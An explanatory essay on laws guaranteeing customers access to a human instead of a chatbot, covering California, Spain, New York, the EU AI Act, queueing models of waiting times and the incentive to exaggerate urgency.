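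California's law covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica. Companies may schedule the conversation with a person within one business day instead of providing it within 15 minutes. Local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. But the law requires only a "good-faith effort" to meet the 15-minute limit, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

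Customers could start exaggerating again if a company has to decide who gets a call now and who gets an appointment tomorrow. If it gives the prompt calls to whoever sounds most upset, customers will learn to sound upset after asking for a person instead of before.

Spain's law applies to large companies and to suppliers of essential services such as energy, water and telecommunications. Its three-minute target gives companies less freedom to choose who waits.

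The American bill aims as much to keep call-centre jobs in the country as to regulate bots. It would also make companies tell callers where an agent is located, and would cut off federal grants and loans to companies that move call centres abroad. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Emotion recognition and emergency triage in the EU

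The EU's AI Act regulates some of the software that decides which customers reach a human agent, though it doesn't give them a general right to one. It defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their voice or face. This definition would probably cover a system that judges annoyance by how loudly and quickly a caller speaks, but it would not cover a sentiment score based only on the words of a support ticket.

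The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A European call centre therefore can't use it to monitor its agents' moods, as some companies do in Yu and colleagues' model, but the centre can use it on callers if it tells them.

The Act classes permitted emotion recognition software as high-risk, along with software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending out ambulances, police or firefighters, or triages emergency patients. High-risk systems must keep logs, meet accuracy standards and allow human oversight. This oversight doesn't guarantee patients a route to a person, because a supervisor can monitor a system without speaking to the patients it turns away.

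These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What an open route does to waiting times

If more people can ask for a human and the company doesn't hire more staff, everyone waits longer. The simplest model has one employee who answers calls in order. Calls arrive at random, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most calls are short and a few are very long. S is the average length of a call, and ρ (rho) is the utilisation, the share of time the employee is busy.

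Suppose a new caller finds L calls ahead on average, counting the one in progress. Each will take another S on average, even the one in progress, because under this distribution the time a call has already lasted is no guide to how much remains. The caller therefore waits L × S and spends (L + 1) × S in the system altogether. By Little's law, the average number of calls in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Since the arrival rate multiplied by S is ρ,

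L = ρ(L + 1), which gives L = ρ / (1 − ρ).

The average wait is 4 call lengths at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The table converts these to minutes for six-minute calls and adds the waits for a team of ten who share one queue.

| Utilisation | Average wait with one employee | Average wait with ten employees |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 minutes | about 1 minute |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 4 minutes |
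| 95% | 114 minutes | about 10 minutes |

The single employee is at 80% utilisation with eight calls an hour and 90% with nine, so one extra call an hour more than doubles the wait. At ten calls an hour, the queue would keep growing until people hung up. A large team answers much faster because callers go to whoever is free first, but its waits rise even more steeply as it gets busier.

A target like Spain's therefore requires spare staff. Ten employees who are busy 70% of the time would answer 95% of six-minute calls within three minutes. If they were busy 80% of the time, they would answer only 85% within three minutes, and at 90% they would answer 59%. Ten employees who are busy 90% of the time would need three more colleagues to reach the target.

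Guaranteeing a route to a person would overwhelm the help desk with 75 slots. If all 100 urgent users and just a fifth of the 900 routine ones asked for a person, 280 people would compete for those slots, and serving them in order of arrival would give urgent users about 27. That is more than the 19 they get when everyone games a threshold of 6, and nobody has to pretend, but it is far below the 75 they get when everyone games a threshold of 8. If more than a third of routine users ask, urgent users do worse than under the gamed threshold of 6. That could easily happen, given that 90% of Americans in the mid-2010s survey wanted a live agent from the outset.

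### Exaggerating to move up the queue

A company with a long queue will want to take urgent calls first, which again gives customers a reason to exaggerate how urgent their calls are.

Suppose the single employee is busy 90% of the time and always takes a priority call next, without interrupting the current one. If ρ₁ is the share of the employee's time that goes to priority calls, the average waits are

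priority callers: ρS / (1 − ρ₁)

other callers: ρS / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)).

| Callers with priority | Their average wait | Everyone else's average wait | Time saved by having priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | 59 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 98 minutes | 88 minutes |
| 90% | 28 minutes | 284 minutes | 256 minutes |
| 100% | 54 minutes | none left | none |

The average wait across all callers is 54 minutes in every row, so priority only moves waiting time from some people to others. Until everyone has priority, each new exaggerator makes exaggeration more worthwhile for the rest, because honest callers fall further behind. Most of them would hang up long before 284 minutes. At the help desk with 75 slots, crowding made exaggeration less worthwhile.

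Strict first come, first served removes the incentive to game the triage, since callers can't change their place in the queue by how they sound. But a caller with a real emergency then waits 54 minutes instead of 6. That delay may be acceptable for refunds but not for chest pain. Strict ordering also favours people who have time to wait, or software to do it for them.

Hiring more staff works better. If the employee were busy only half the time and a tenth of callers had priority, priority would save about three minutes, so callers would have little reason to lie to get it. Staff could use the spare time to read requests that the software was about to refuse.

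New York's estimated wait could have mixed effects. A caller who hears "54 minutes" may send an email instead, which shortens the queue. Another may realise how much time they could save by telling the triage system a convincing story.

### The business objection and the consumer case

Businesses object mainly to the cost. In June 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against AB 1609, arguing that the bill would be expensive to comply with and could worsen service and raise costs for consumers (CalChamber, 2026). Gartner's figures support the point about compliance costs, since each contact that moves from self-service to an employee adds $11.66. A company with $500 million in revenue and a million self-service contacts a year would pay about $1.2 million more, or 0.2% of revenue, if a tenth of those contacts moved. The real increase would be smaller if the bot had only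 delayed some customers who needed a person anyway.

A guaranteed route to a person could plausibly make service worse if companies don't hire more staff. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that chatbots answer large numbers of routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour. People who insist on a human for a routine question give up that speed and lengthen the wait for people whose questions the bot can't answer.

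Businesses also objected to fixed time limits. An earlier version of the bill required companies to connect customers within five minutes, which Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid. Demand for support comes in bursts, so a company that had to meet that limit at its busiest hour would have idle staff for much of the day. Legislators had raised the limit to 15 minutes by April. They also confined it to a ten-hour business day, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2026).

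The best evidence for guaranteeing consumers a route to a person concerns billing disputes. Brinsa reports that New York justified its rule by citing a 2023 Gartner survey, in which customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes. These figures suggest that companies shouldn't make a bot the only way to challenge a charge. They don't show that human agents would have done better, because billing disputes are harder to settle and some customers are wrong.

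Dislike of chatbots is weaker evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) states that "everybody hates them", but people can hate a system that serves them adequately. Some supporters have a stake in the outcome. A district council of the Communications Workers of America sponsored AB 1609, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), and a union gains members when companies need more staff. Neither the union's interest in membership nor the chamber's interest in low costs makes their arguments wrong.

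Some customers don't need a conversation. One anonymous commenter on New York's proposal had yelled at a pharmacy's phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message the staff had asked for. A voicemail inbox would have been enough. This supports the alternatives in the city's rule, as long as someone listens to the messages.

A right to ask for a person also doesn't help people much if they don't use it. Some patients in Valasaki and colleagues' study worried about bothering a GP, and a button marked "speak to a person" wouldn't have reassured them. Even with an open route, a service still has to notice people in need and offer them help.

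Neither side has good evidence of how making a company's human option easy to find affects waiting times, abuse of staff or repeat contacts. Abuse could fall because customers would no longer have to struggle with a bot first, or rise because they had spent a long time on hold.

California's law offers a chance to find out. The April version defined a customer as someone who lives in the state, so a national company could open the route only to Californians and compare them with its customers in other states, before and after January. The company would have to check addresses against its own records, because callers elsewhere would soon learn to say they lived in California.
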